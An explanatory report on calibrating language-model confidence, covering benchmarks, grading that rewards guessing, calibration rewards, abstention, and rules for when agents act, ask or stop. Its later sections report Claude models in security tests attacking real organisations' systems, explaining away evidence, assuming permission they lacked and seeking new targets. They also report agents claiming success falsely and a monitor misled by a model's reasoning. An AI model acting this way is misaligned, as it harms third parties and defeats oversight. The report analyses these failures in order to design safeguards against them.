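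*Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) compared three of these methods on a small model trained to answer questions by combining facts from several paragraphs. It also tested a kind of probe that takes more compute, a second language model trained to judge the first one's answers. The table gives the calibration error (the average gap between confidence and the share of right answers) and the AUC, here the chance that a right answer gets a higher confidence than a wrong one. The unfamiliar questions came from six other question sets.

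| Source of the probability | Calibration error, familiar questions | AUC, familiar questions | Calibration error, unfamiliar questions | AUC, unfamiliar questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated percentage | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Token probabilities | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.42 | 0.60 |
| Probe | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.38 | 0.53 |
| Second language model | 0.07 | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.58 |

The model got 63% of the familiar questions right, and its stated percentages did as badly as a constant 100% would have. The token probabilities were almost as overconfident, but they were the best at ranking right answers above wrong ones. Like the mammogram scores, they could make a good trigger once someone had used marked answers to set the threshold. The probe was fairly well calibrated on familiar questions but barely separated right answers from wrong ones, so it had probably learned little more than the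 model's average accuracy.

### How well recent models are calibrated

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, tested stated percentages from 15 models made by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Each model answered 200 multiple-choice questions three times and gave a confidence from 0 to 100 with each answer. The questions were private, so the models could not have seen them in training. They covered spatial reasoning, exact arithmetic, the recall of particular words from well-known books, and facts that a model could hardly know, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day.

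The test used the Brier score, on which lower is better. Someone who picks one of four answers at random and always states 25% confidence scores 0.25 × 0.75² + 0.75 × 0.25², or 0.1875, on average. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best, with 0.103. A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105. Five of the models did worse than 0.1875. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did worst, with 0.367, and nearly all of its stated percentages were either close to 25% or above 80%.

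The Brier score improves with accuracy as well as calibration, so the best models did well partly because they knew more answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro got 82.7% right and would have scored 0.143 if it had stated 82.7% confidence every time. Its actual score was much better because it also tended to be more confident when it was right.

Larger models did better than smaller ones from the same generation, but newer models weren't always better than older ones. Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident in all four categories, which is usually safer than being overconfident.

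These results come from 200 questions with four options each, and models have done much worse elsewhere. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) reports that on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert questions, most models had calibration errors above 70% at a time when none got more than 30% right. In the triage test, ChatGPT Health's confidence was barely higher for right answers than for wrong ones. A hospital or law firm therefore can't assume that a good calibration result for one model on one kind of question will hold for its own model and questions.

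### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Kalai and colleagues (2025) trace confident errors to two stages of training. The first is *pretraining*, in which a model learns to predict the text in a huge collection of documents. This tends to produce well-calibrated probabilities, but a calibrated model can still write falsehoods. For example, a model that has never seen a certain person's birthday may reasonably give each date a chance of about 1 in 365. But when it completes the sentence "She was born on", it picks one date and writes it as a fact. The reader sees only this point estimate and can't tell that the distribution behind it was almost flat.

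The paper proves a lower limit on such errors for facts that follow no pattern. Apart from small corrections, a calibrated pretrained model's error rate on these facts is at least the share of them that appear exactly once in its training data. If 20% of birthdays appear exactly once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The proof builds on Alan Turing's idea that the number of things seen only once indicates how much remains unseen.

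Later training could teach the model to say "I don't know" in these cases. But developers choose between models and training methods largely by their benchmark scores, and nine of the ten influential benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues reviewed give no credit for saying "I don't know". Under right-or-wrong grading, even a guess with a 5% chance of being right scores higher on average than that answer. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) adds that training on human ratings rewards confident answers whether or not they are correct.

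This can distort a comparison between models. For example, Kalai and colleagues tested two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions.

| | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 20.6% | 16.0% |
| Wrong | 76.8% | 20.8% |
| No answer | 2.6% | 63.2% |

o4-mini scored higher than GPT-5-mini on accuracy alone, but it gave almost four times as many wrong answers. When both models were instructed to always make their best guess, GPT-5-mini got 21.8% right and o4-mini 20.2%. GPT-5-mini had therefore scored lower because it declined to answer so often, not because it was less able to answer correctly.

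### The confidence target

The proposed remedy is to put a confidence target t in the instructions and grade accordingly. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. If the model has a probability p of being right, answering earns an average of

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t).

This is positive only when p is greater than t, so the model should answer only when its confidence is above the target. A target of 50% means a penalty of 1 point, 75% means 3 points (the 2025 paper misprints this as 2), and 90% means 9. A target of zero gives ordinary grading, so the model should always guess.

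This is a cost-loss trigger in which the protective action is declining to answer. With a confidence target of 90%, a model loses 1 point if it declines a question it would have answered correctly and 9 points if it answers wrongly, so it should decline whenever its chance of being wrong is above 1/(1 + 9), or 10%.

In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues tried this on SimpleQA with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. The models declined to answer more often as the penalty for a wrong answer rose. But at penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero, so they would have done better by never answering. At a penalty of 3, a negative score means that fewer than 75% of a model's answers were right, although its instructions made answering worthwhile only when the chance of being right was above 75%.

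The experiment also tested a simple safeguard in which each model answered twice, judged whether its two answers were consistent, and declined to answer if they weren't. The table compares the models' scores with and without this check.

| Model | Ordinary accuracy | Ordinary accuracy with check | Score at stated penalty of 1 | Score at stated penalty of 1 with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
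| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

The check lowers every model's accuracy, so a company that judged its models by accuracy would reject it, even though it improves every model's score when the scoring includes a stated penalty.

Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that users rarely state a confidence target. A single target also treats all mistakes alike, but misstating how many people a lift can carry is worse than guessing an acronym wrong, and overestimating the lift's capacity is worse than underestimating it. The target works well in an exam, but when a model is in use, someone still has to decide how bad each kind of mistake would be.

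### Training on confidence as well as correctness

Developers usually train models to reason by having them write many solutions and rewarding those that reach the right answer. This reward is the same for a lucky guess as for a sound solution. Damani and colleagues changed it in a method called RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards). The model gives an answer and a confidence q between 0 and 1, and its reward is

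c − (q − c)²,

where c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A right answer at 90% confidence earns 0.99, and a wrong one loses 0.81. A wrong answer at 10% confidence loses only 0.01.

If an answer has a probability p of being right, the average reward works out to

p² − (q − p)².

The second term is smallest when q equals p, so the model does best by stating its true chance of being right. The first term grows with p, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

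If the developer replaced the squared term with a logarithmic score, the model could learn to give wrong answers on purpose whenever a question was hard. An honest answer with a 50% chance of being right would earn an average of 0.5 − 0.69, or −0.19, while a deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of 0% would earn 0.

On the familiar questions, RLCR reduced calibration error from 0.37 to 0.03 and hardly changed accuracy (62.1%, compared with 63.0% under ordinary training). On the unfamiliar questions, it reduced the error from 0.46 to 0.21, which was better than any method in the earlier table but still large.

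Most of the improvement came from the reward. RLCR also has the model analyze its uncertainty in writing before it states its confidence, but asking the ordinarily trained model for the same analysis only reduced its error from 0.37 to 0.34. A model trained with the new reward still had an error of 0.09 when it skipped the analysis, and its responses were less than half as long.

A later paper, *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026), reports a similar result. Training cut the calibration error from 0.383 to 0.049, and accuracy rose slightly, from 34.5% to 35.8%. The paper suggests that the model already contained information about which answers were likely to be wrong, and that training mainly improved how it used that information to state its confidence.

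### Reasoning models and unanswerable questions

Sometimes a model should decline to answer no matter how much it knows. For example, a dog's owner might ask how much of a drug to give when the vet has prescribed 5 mg per kilogram, but not mention the dog's weight. In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) collected more than 35,000 unanswerable questions, including ones with missing facts, false premises or answers that had changed since the model's training. They tested 20 models and found that increasing a model's size from 8 billion to 405 billion parameters made almost no difference to how often it declined.

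Training in reasoning made models worse at declining to answer. Two models with this training declined 24% less often, on average, than the models they were built from. They did worse even on mathematics and science, the main subjects of their training. When the researchers deleted the facts needed to solve a problem, the reasoning models often invented replacements. They often expressed doubt in their written reasoning but left it out of the final answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise found that reasoning models have an internal sign that a problem can't be solved, but fail to say so.

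The cause seems to be the reward more than the reasoning, because RLCR also trains a model to reason and it improves calibration. On ConfidenceBench, GPT-5 scored 0.141 at low reasoning effort and about 0.12 at the two higher settings. But those questions all had a right answer, so they don't show whether newer models are better at noticing that a fact is missing. AbstentionBench tested models from 2024 and 2025, and used another language model to decide which responses counted as declining. That model was right 88% of the time on a sample that people checked, so small differences between the tested models mean little.

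When given instructions describing when to decline, the models declined more often but were not much more likely to decline questions they could answer. Kirichenko and colleagues recommend such instructions as a practical measure but doubt that they fix the underlying weakness.

A model that declines to answer can still be useful. It could ask the owner for the dog's weight, or explain how to multiply that weight by 5 mg. Both responses let the person supply what the model can't know, as did the conditional advice that chatbots gave the patient with ketoacidosis.

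### What readers infer from the wording

Even if a model's internal confidence is well calibrated, readers may misjudge how likely its answers are to be right. In *What large language models know and what people think they know* (2025), Steyvers and colleagues asked people to read a model's answers and explanations and judge how likely each answer was to be right. People overestimated the model's accuracy when they read its usual explanations. Longer explanations made them more confident in the answers, even when the answers were no more accurate.

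The researchers then changed the wording of the explanations to match the model's internal confidence. People's judgements moved closer to that confidence, and they became better at telling right answers from wrong ones. A system that calculates a good probability but sounds equally sure of every answer therefore wastes much of that information. Detailed explanations can also mislead readers who take length as a sign of reliability.

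Low-confidence warnings may not be enough for readers who ignore them. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model that always gave wrong answers with 0% confidence would have zero calibration error. In many applications, it would be better to withhold such answers than to show them with a warning.

### A number, a range or the reasons for doubt

A single probability is the easiest output to use as a trigger. Software can compare it with a threshold, and users for whom mistakes have different consequences can set different thresholds, which they can't do if the model determines when to decline. Developers can also check the probabilities against actual outcomes. The road-salting experiments suggest that people can use probabilities too, at least when they know what a mistake will cost.

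But a percentage can be an odd way to answer. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a model that states it is 1/365 certain that a birthday is March 7th. They prefer a model that gives the most useful answer it can while meeting the confidence target, so it might answer "sometime in autumn" if it isn't sure enough of a date. For numbers and dates, this means giving a range, which is often more helpful than an exact figure with a low percentage. An engineer who learns that a bridge can probably carry between 18 and 25 tonnes can plan for 18. With "20 tonnes, 40% confident", the engineer has to guess how far below 20 tonnes the limit might be.

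A range can also describe the confidence itself, as in "between 60% and 90% likely to be right". Such a range is useful mainly for deciding whether to look for more information before acting, as with the two sepsis patients who both had a 6% risk. But developers can't get a trustworthy range by asking the model for its confidence several times. Damani and colleagues found that the stated confidence in a given answer usually varied little between attempts, even on question sets where it was badly calibrated. The range would look narrow because every attempt shared the same error.

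A model's reasons for doubt are most useful when someone can act on them. "I don't know the dog's weight" helps the owner more than "60% confident" because the owner can supply the weight. Reasons can also reveal that the model has misunderstood the question. But software can't easily compare a paragraph with a threshold, and the model may generate reasons that have little to do with why it is likely to be wrong. The Steyvers study also supports keeping the reasons short.

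These forms suit different users, and a system can produce more than one. A program that routes questions to human reviewers needs the number, while a person acting on the answer often does better with a range or the missing fact, followed by the number.

### Checking a stated confidence

Critics can object that a stated confidence is only another estimate from the same model whose answer is in doubt. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* makes a version of this argument and adds that a model trained to continue text will, by default, continue rather than decline. That may be true, but later training can change the default. GPT-5-mini, for example, declined to answer 63% of the SimpleQA questions.

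The objection is stronger for unfamiliar questions. Even after RLCR, calibration error was seven times as large on the unfamiliar sets as on the familiar ones. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 9, and declining scores 0, so the model answers whenever its confidence is at least 90%. If only 70% of its answers at 90% confidence are right, they score an average of 0.7 − 0.3 × 9 = −2 points each. Answering would then be much worse than declining, and nobody could tell from the stated confidence.

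*Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (Rabanser, 2025) explains why calibration alone can't correct a bad ranking of answers by confidence. A model that states 80% confidence in every answer is perfectly calibrated if 80% of its answers are right, but its stated confidence doesn't help users tell right answers from wrong ones. If the model's accuracy differs between subjects, such as history and chemistry, a separate record of its accuracy in each would help.

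Rabanser shows that whoever trains the model can also deliberately distort its uncertainty signals to hide errors or deny people a service, while the model stays accurate. A lender, for example, could train a model to report high uncertainty about applicants from one group, then use that uncertainty as the reason to refuse them. The proposed defence combines calibration audits with cryptographic proof that the lender is using the audited model. The audit can work only if its test cases include people from the affected group.

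Weather forecasters' probabilities are estimates, as a language model's are, and people trust them because of the forecasters' record. A company can build a similar record for a language model by grading a sample of the model's answers to its own users' questions. If 72 of 100 answers given with "90%" confidence were right, the company should treat the next "90%" as about 72%, give or take roughly 9 points. The company needs a new record whenever the model or the mix of questions changes.

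The company can check for overconfidence without knowing the right answers. It can ask a question several times and add up the average confidence the model gives to each different answer. If only one answer can be right, the total should not be more than 100%. Damani and colleagues found totals above this on unfamiliar questions, even after RLCR, though the excess was smaller than with ordinary training. A total above 100% proves that the model is overconfident, but a model that repeats one wrong answer will pass this check.

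Even a long record may be too short to verify very high stated confidence. To be 95% sure that answers marked "99.9%" are wrong no more than once in 1,000, a tester would need to see about 3,000 such answers in a row without a mistake.

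## AI agents that must act, ask or stop

A person can check a language model's answer before acting on it. An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by running commands, using websites or moving a robot, so it may act on a mistake before anyone checks. Its developers therefore need a rule for when it should go ahead, ask a person or stop.

Mistakes add up over a long task. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and never recovers from an error, it will finish a 50-step task correctly about 61% of the time. To raise that to 95%, it would need to get about 99.9% of steps right. Real agents notice and fix some of their errors, so these figures are too pessimistic for work that can be redone. But noticing doesn't help after an agent has deleted the only copy of a file. If each action carries a 0.1% risk of irreversible harm, the agent has a 63% chance of causing such harm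 at least once in 1,000 actions.

### When a question is worth its cost

Asking takes up a person's time and attention. An agent should ask when the expected loss the answer would avoid outweighs the interruption. This is the cost-loss rule, with the question as the protective action.

Suppose an agent is testing the security of a company network that is probably simulated but has a 5% chance of being real. Going ahead gains 10 units but does 1,000 units of harm if the network is real. (All these figures are invented.) The expected harm is 5% of 1,000, or 50, so going ahead loses 40 units on average. The agent should not do it, even though "simulation" is easily the best single guess. If someone can tell the agent for certain whether the network is real, asking is better than stopping, because there is a 95% chance that the agent can then go ahead safely. Asking therefore gains 9.5 units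 on average, minus any loss from the interruption.

| Chance the network is real | Average result of going ahead | Best choice without asking | Average result with a correct answer | Value of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9 | Go ahead | 9.99 | 0.99 |
| 0.5% | 5 | Go ahead | 9.95 | 4.95 |
| 1% | 0 | Either | 9.9 | 9.9 |
| 5% | −40 | Stop | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| 50% | −490 | Stop | 5 | 5 |
| 90% | −890 | Stop | 1 | 1 |

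If an interruption counts as a loss of 2 units, the agent should go ahead when the chance is below about 0.2%, ask when it is between 0.2% and 80%, and stop when it is higher. The answer is most useful at 1%, where going ahead and stopping are equally good, even though the agent is least sure about the network at 50%. An agent that asks only when it is very uncertain would therefore not ask at 1%.

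The person's answer may also be wrong. If a tired reviewer approves 10% of the real networks by mistake, the value of asking at a 5% chance falls from 9.5 to about 4.6. At 20%, asking is worse than stopping, even if the interruption has no downside. Asking too often can therefore backfire in the same way as frequent sepsis alerts.

### KnowNo, a robot that asks which bowl

*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) describes KnowNo, a system that decides when a robot should ask for help. In one example, the instruction is "place the bowl in the microwave" and there is a plastic bowl and a metal one on the counter.

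In KnowNo, a language model first writes four possible next steps for a robot, labelled A to D, and the software adds E, "an option not listed here". The model then chooses a letter, and the software reads the probability it gives to each. KnowNo forms a prediction set from every option whose probability is above a threshold. If only one option remains, the robot carries it out, and if more than one remains, it asks the person to choose.

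KnowNo sets the threshold by conformal prediction, using about 400 example scenarios in which people have marked the right step. In a task with several steps, what the robot does first changes what it faces next, so the steps can't be treated as interchangeable cases. KnowNo therefore treats each whole task as one case and scores it by the lowest probability the model gave to any of the correct steps. If that probability is above the threshold, the set at every step contains the right one, so the guarantee covers the whole task.

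In one test, a robot arm sorted three toy food items according to a person's preferences, only some of which the model had been given. Ren and colleagues set a target of 75% success and ran 50 trials with KnowNo and 50 with a simpler rule, which adds options in order of probability until their total probability reaches a chosen level.

| Rule for asking | Tasks completed | Steps with a question | Tasks with a question |
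|---|---|---|---|
| KnowNo | 74% | 58% | 92% |
| Simpler rule | 72% | 72% | 100% |
| Never ask | 38% | 0% | 0% |

KnowNo nearly doubled the success rate, but the robot needed help in almost every task. If each task took three steps, the robot asked about 1.7 questions and gained 0.36 successes per task, or roughly one extra success for every five questions. Asking is worthwhile only if the burden of each question is less than about a fifth of the value of a finished task.

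The guarantee applies to the plan, and assumes that the text given to the model describes the scene correctly and that the robot can carry out each step. In an office kitchen, with a target of 85%, the plan was right in 87% of trials but the robot completed only 76% of the tasks. The guarantee also requires new scenarios to be like the examples, and people to answer correctly. It doesn't require a good language model. With GPT-3.5, which had a bias towards options D and E, KnowNo still met its target in simulation but had to ask for help 86% of the time.

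KnowNo also counts every mistake as one failure, whether the robot chooses the wrong snack or puts a metal bowl in the microwave. The robot needs a person's help much more in the second case, but KnowNo uses the same threshold for both.

*Certified Predictive Value-of-Advice Gating* (Shihab, Swaqeeb and Al Ahsan, 2026) studies a more recent method, in which a learning agent in a simulated world can pay to ask a language model for advice. Before asking, the agent predicts the possible replies, works out what it would do after each, and estimates how much better off it would be on average. It then subtracts a margin for error and asks only if the remainder exceeds the price. It uses a separate check to decide whether to follow the advice.

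In a task where the agent had to reach an object, this rule did slightly better than never asking, and used about 80 questions. An agent that asked at every step used about 3,400 and did worse than one that never asked, because the adviser was often wrong. But the rule did not clearly pick the right moments to ask, since an agent that asked the same number of questions early in each attempt did about as well. In a second task, the agent asked about 60 questions with no measurable benefit. A version with a fully proved margin never asked, because the margin was larger than any possible benefit. These results suggest that the terms of this simple formula are hard to estimate even in a toy world.

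### Agents' forecasts of their own success

An agent could use its own chance of failure to estimate the benefit of asking. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked agents to estimate that chance before, during and after a task. All the results showed overconfidence, and some agents that succeeded 22% of the time predicted a 77% success rate.

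An error of that size reverses decisions. Suppose a successful change to a program gains 10 units and a faulty one loses 20. At a 77% chance of success, making the change gains 3.1 units on average, while at 22% it loses 13.4. An agent that estimates 77% when the true chance is 22% would go ahead with work that it should hand to a person.

Overconfidence before starting a task is common too. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) had models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families estimate their chance of success on 1,140 Python tasks before trying them. Every model predicted a higher success rate than it achieved, though the Claude models seemed to get less overconfident with each generation. Most of the models were better than chance at predicting which tasks they would solve, so a developer could make some use of their estimates by adjusting them to fit past results.

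Kaddour and colleagues found that agents' estimates before starting a task tended to separate successes from failures better than their estimates when reviewing finished work, although the difference was not always significant. This is odd, because the agent has more information at the end. By then, though, it has written a plausible solution and reasons for it, which may make it more confident whether or not they are right. Telling the agent to look for bugs gave the best calibration.

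Robots can make the same mistake. *From Language to Action* (2026) had language models plan tasks for a simulated robot, then compared each model's report of whether it had succeeded with the actual state of the simulated world. Every model that failed any trials reported success in some of those trials, and DeepSeek V3.1 reported success in every trial. Claude did not fail, so the study doesn't show whether it would report a failure correctly. An agent that wrongly reports success has no reason to ask for help, so it is safer to check the result directly, for example by running a program's tests or confirming that an object is where it should be.

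The number of steps an agent has taken can predict failure better than its stated confidence. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) tested two small agents on household tasks in a text-based game. Before any training in confidence, they completed 20.1% and 36.9% of the tasks. In one test, the weaker agent gave its chance of success as exactly 50% at the start of every task. In comparisons between attempts at the same task, the agents' stated confidence had an AUC of about 0.65, while the number of steps taken so far had an AUC of 0.68 to 0.75. Step count might therefore be a better trigger for making these agents ask for help before they fail.

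### Tests that reached real systems

In 2026, Anthropic found that its Claude models had broken into real organisations' computer systems during security tests. It described the first three cases in July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In September, it added a fourth and published an assessment of the models' reasoning. British government testers reported a separate case in August. They had given the model internet access on purpose, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

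In each of the four cases, the model had to find a secret hidden in a fictional organisation's system. The instructions said the model had no internet access, but a setup error had left the connection open. None of the instructions listed the systems the model was allowed to touch.

Anthropic reported in July that the models seemed to have attacked real targets because they mistook the targets for part of the simulation. By September the company thought it had relied too much on what the models wrote, and it described their reasoning as biased towards continuing the task.

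Claude Mythos 5 is the clearest example. Researchers took each piece of evidence the model had seen during the test and showed it by itself to a fresh copy. The fresh copies judged that 79% of the pieces probably came from real systems. During the test, the model had clearly labelled only about 1% as signs of the real internet and had treated most of the rest as part of an elaborate simulation.

An agent that explains away signs that a system is real one at a time can miss how strong they are together. Suppose the chance that the system is real starts at 1%, and the agent sees ten independent signs that are each twice as likely on a real system as in a simulation. Together they multiply the odds by about 1,000 and raise the chance to 91%, but an agent that dismisses each one stays at 1%. The agent can always explain a sign by assuming a more detailed simulation, but a simulation that copies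 the whole internet is far less likely than an ordinary one, and the agent has to include that in its estimate.

Researchers paused a replay of the test and asked Mythos 5 for the chance that its target was real. It answered 5%. When they asked why it was going ahead, it called that answer "a lazy hedge" and lowered it to 1–2% or less, though it had no new information about the target. Under the invented costs above, going ahead at 5% has an expected harm of 50 against a gain of 10. Even at 1–2%, the expected harm is 10 to 20, so going ahead would at best break even. More generally, when the model had admitted that real harm was possible and was asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission 56% of the time and stopped or scaled back only 7% of the time.

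A better probability estimate would not have been enough to prevent the harmful step. When researchers added signs at one point in the replay that the system was real, the share of replays in which the model said it might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the model took the harmful step about as often as before. It dropped its original plan only when a message stated outright that the system was on the public internet, and in 22% of those replays it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

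Claude Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. It recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company had agreed to take part. When asked what the system was, it gave average probabilities of 47% to a real company working with the organisers, 27% to a system built for the exercise and 25% to an unrelated company. The single best estimate supported going ahead, but if attacking an unrelated company is assigned a harm of 1,000, a 25% chance of doing so carries an expected harm of 250. When researchers asked who had given permission, the model conceded every time that it had none.

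In the other two cases, the models had no working way to stop, so the threshold for stopping made no difference. An internal research model lost its assigned target when the machine shut down, and then moved on to other people's systems. In replays where the instructions let it end a broken task without penalty, it did so every time within four turns of losing the target. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to give up eight times, but the command to end the task did not work.

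These figures call for caution because Anthropic was assessing its own models, used other language models to classify much of what they wrote, and ran the replays from transcripts that already contained harmful actions. Anthropic has more confidence in comparisons between conditions than in single percentages, and METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models, is running an independent investigation. In simulated versions of the tests, the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took a severely harmful action in about a third of runs, compared with 82% for Mythos 5. The newer models did so only after writing, correctly, that the environment was fake.

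### The case for fixed prohibitions

The expected-harm calculation would have stopped Mythos 5 at its first estimate of 5%. But an agent that can lower its estimate when challenged could have lowered it to 0.5%, and the same calculation would then have approved the attack. Nobody could have shown from the model's record that 0.5% was wrong, because checking such a small probability takes hundreds of similar cases.

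This gets worse when an agent keeps looking for a way to finish its task. Suppose every available route has a true 5% chance of harming a real system, and the agent's estimate for each has a 10% chance of falling below the 1% break-even point. If these errors are independent, the agent has a 65% chance of finding an "acceptable" route within ten tries. That route is as dangerous as the others, and the agent chose it only because its estimate was too low. The internal research model behaved somewhat like this. When researchers showed it unmistakable evidence that its targets were real, it left them alone but always began searching for others.

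A fixed prohibition doesn't depend on the agent's estimate. In replays of the Opus 4.7 case, stronger evidence that the company was real made no difference, but a message that access was prohibited stopped the model from touching the company's system at all.

Written prohibitions can become less effective within a few turns, however. Mythos 5 stopped immediately in 90% of replays when a reminder to use only the systems named in its task was the last text in its input, but it stopped in only 40% when the reminder came three turns earlier. Models can also reinterpret a rule. In later tests, one wrote that publishing a package to a software registry wasn't "attacking" it. It is therefore safer to enforce the most important prohibitions with software outside the model, for example by blocking every network address that isn't on an approved list.

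Some prohibitions still require the agent to estimate a probability. An agent told "Never attack a real system" must judge whether a system is real, which is the judgement that failed. It can follow "Connect only to these six machines" without making that judgement, and other software can check that it does.

### What prohibitions cost

Defenders of calculated risk can reply that a prohibition also blocks useful work, and that nobody can list every dangerous action in advance. An agent forbidden to change a company's live database, for example, could not stop a faulty program that was deleting records from it. The agent could call someone, but the records might be gone before anyone answered.

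Whether an agent should follow a prohibition or calculate the risk depends largely on how bad the harm could be. Suppose an agent has 1,000 chances to take a certain kind of action, each worth 10 units, and 10 of them would cause harm. An imperfect risk check approves 900 of the 990 harmless actions and 2 of the 10 harmful ones, for a gain of 9,020 units before subtracting any harm. A prohibition gains and loses nothing. If each harmful action does 1,000 units of harm, the check has a net gain of 7,020. If each does 10,000, the check has a net loss of 10,980. The two approaches are equal when each does about 4,500. Prohibitions therefore make most sense for a short list of actions that could have very bad outcomes, and calculation makes more sense for ordinary work.

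Prohibitions don't remove the need for calculation either, since someone has to decide what to prohibit. But people can do that in advance, as the developers of ACAS X do when they set the penalties in its table. They then have time to argue about the figures and aren't halfway through a task they are trying to finish.

### Combining the two

A design can use both fixed rules and the agent's own estimate of harm if the estimate can add restrictions but never remove them. Software would block forbidden actions, and a person would have to approve irreversible ones. Within those limits, the agent would calculate expected harm and could stop or ask earlier than the rules require. An overconfident agent would get no extra freedom from a low estimate, but an agent with a well-founded doubt could still act on it and prevent harm that the rules missed.

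The estimate can also come from a system that hasn't read the agent's arguments. Anthropic tested a monitor that reviews transcripts afterwards, and it flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions because it accepted the model's written reasoning that everything was simulated. When researchers removed the reasoning and left the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about half. For the internal research model, though, the monitor needed the reasoning, because the harm wasn't apparent from the actions alone. Running the monitor both with and without the reasoning, and acting if either version flags something, would cover both cases but produce more false alerts.

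Anthropic's coding product already combines rules with user approval. In its "auto mode", a separate model checks each proposed action against a list of rules and blocks any that break them. After three blocks in a row, it prompts the user. Anthropic estimates that auto mode would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the internal research model's, perhaps because these closely resembled a normal security exercise. At a 7% block rate, three blocks in a row would be rare, so the user would rarely be prompted.

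Agents also have options that fall between going ahead and stopping. Simeone suggests including "safe" actions, whose results are acceptable whatever the true situation is. For example, an agent asked to clean up a database could move the records to an archive instead of deleting them. If that cut the harm of a mistake from 1,000 units to 20, a 5% chance of a mistake would have an expected harm of 1 unit, and the agent could go ahead without interrupting anyone.

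Developers have begun to publish rules of this kind. In September 2026, Microsoft AI released a draft *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, which is meant to keep people in control of the company's models. The 37-page draft is intended to guide development from 2027, according to *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026). *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026) reports that the company's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, described it as a constitution of sorts for future models. *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that the draft bans certain actions outright and that Microsoft has asked for comments on it.

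Such bans have to hold even when a model can't find a permitted way to finish its task. In three of the four Anthropic cases, the models moved on to real systems when they couldn't find one. A useful test would give a model a task that it can't finish within the rules and a working way to give up, then count how often it gives up.
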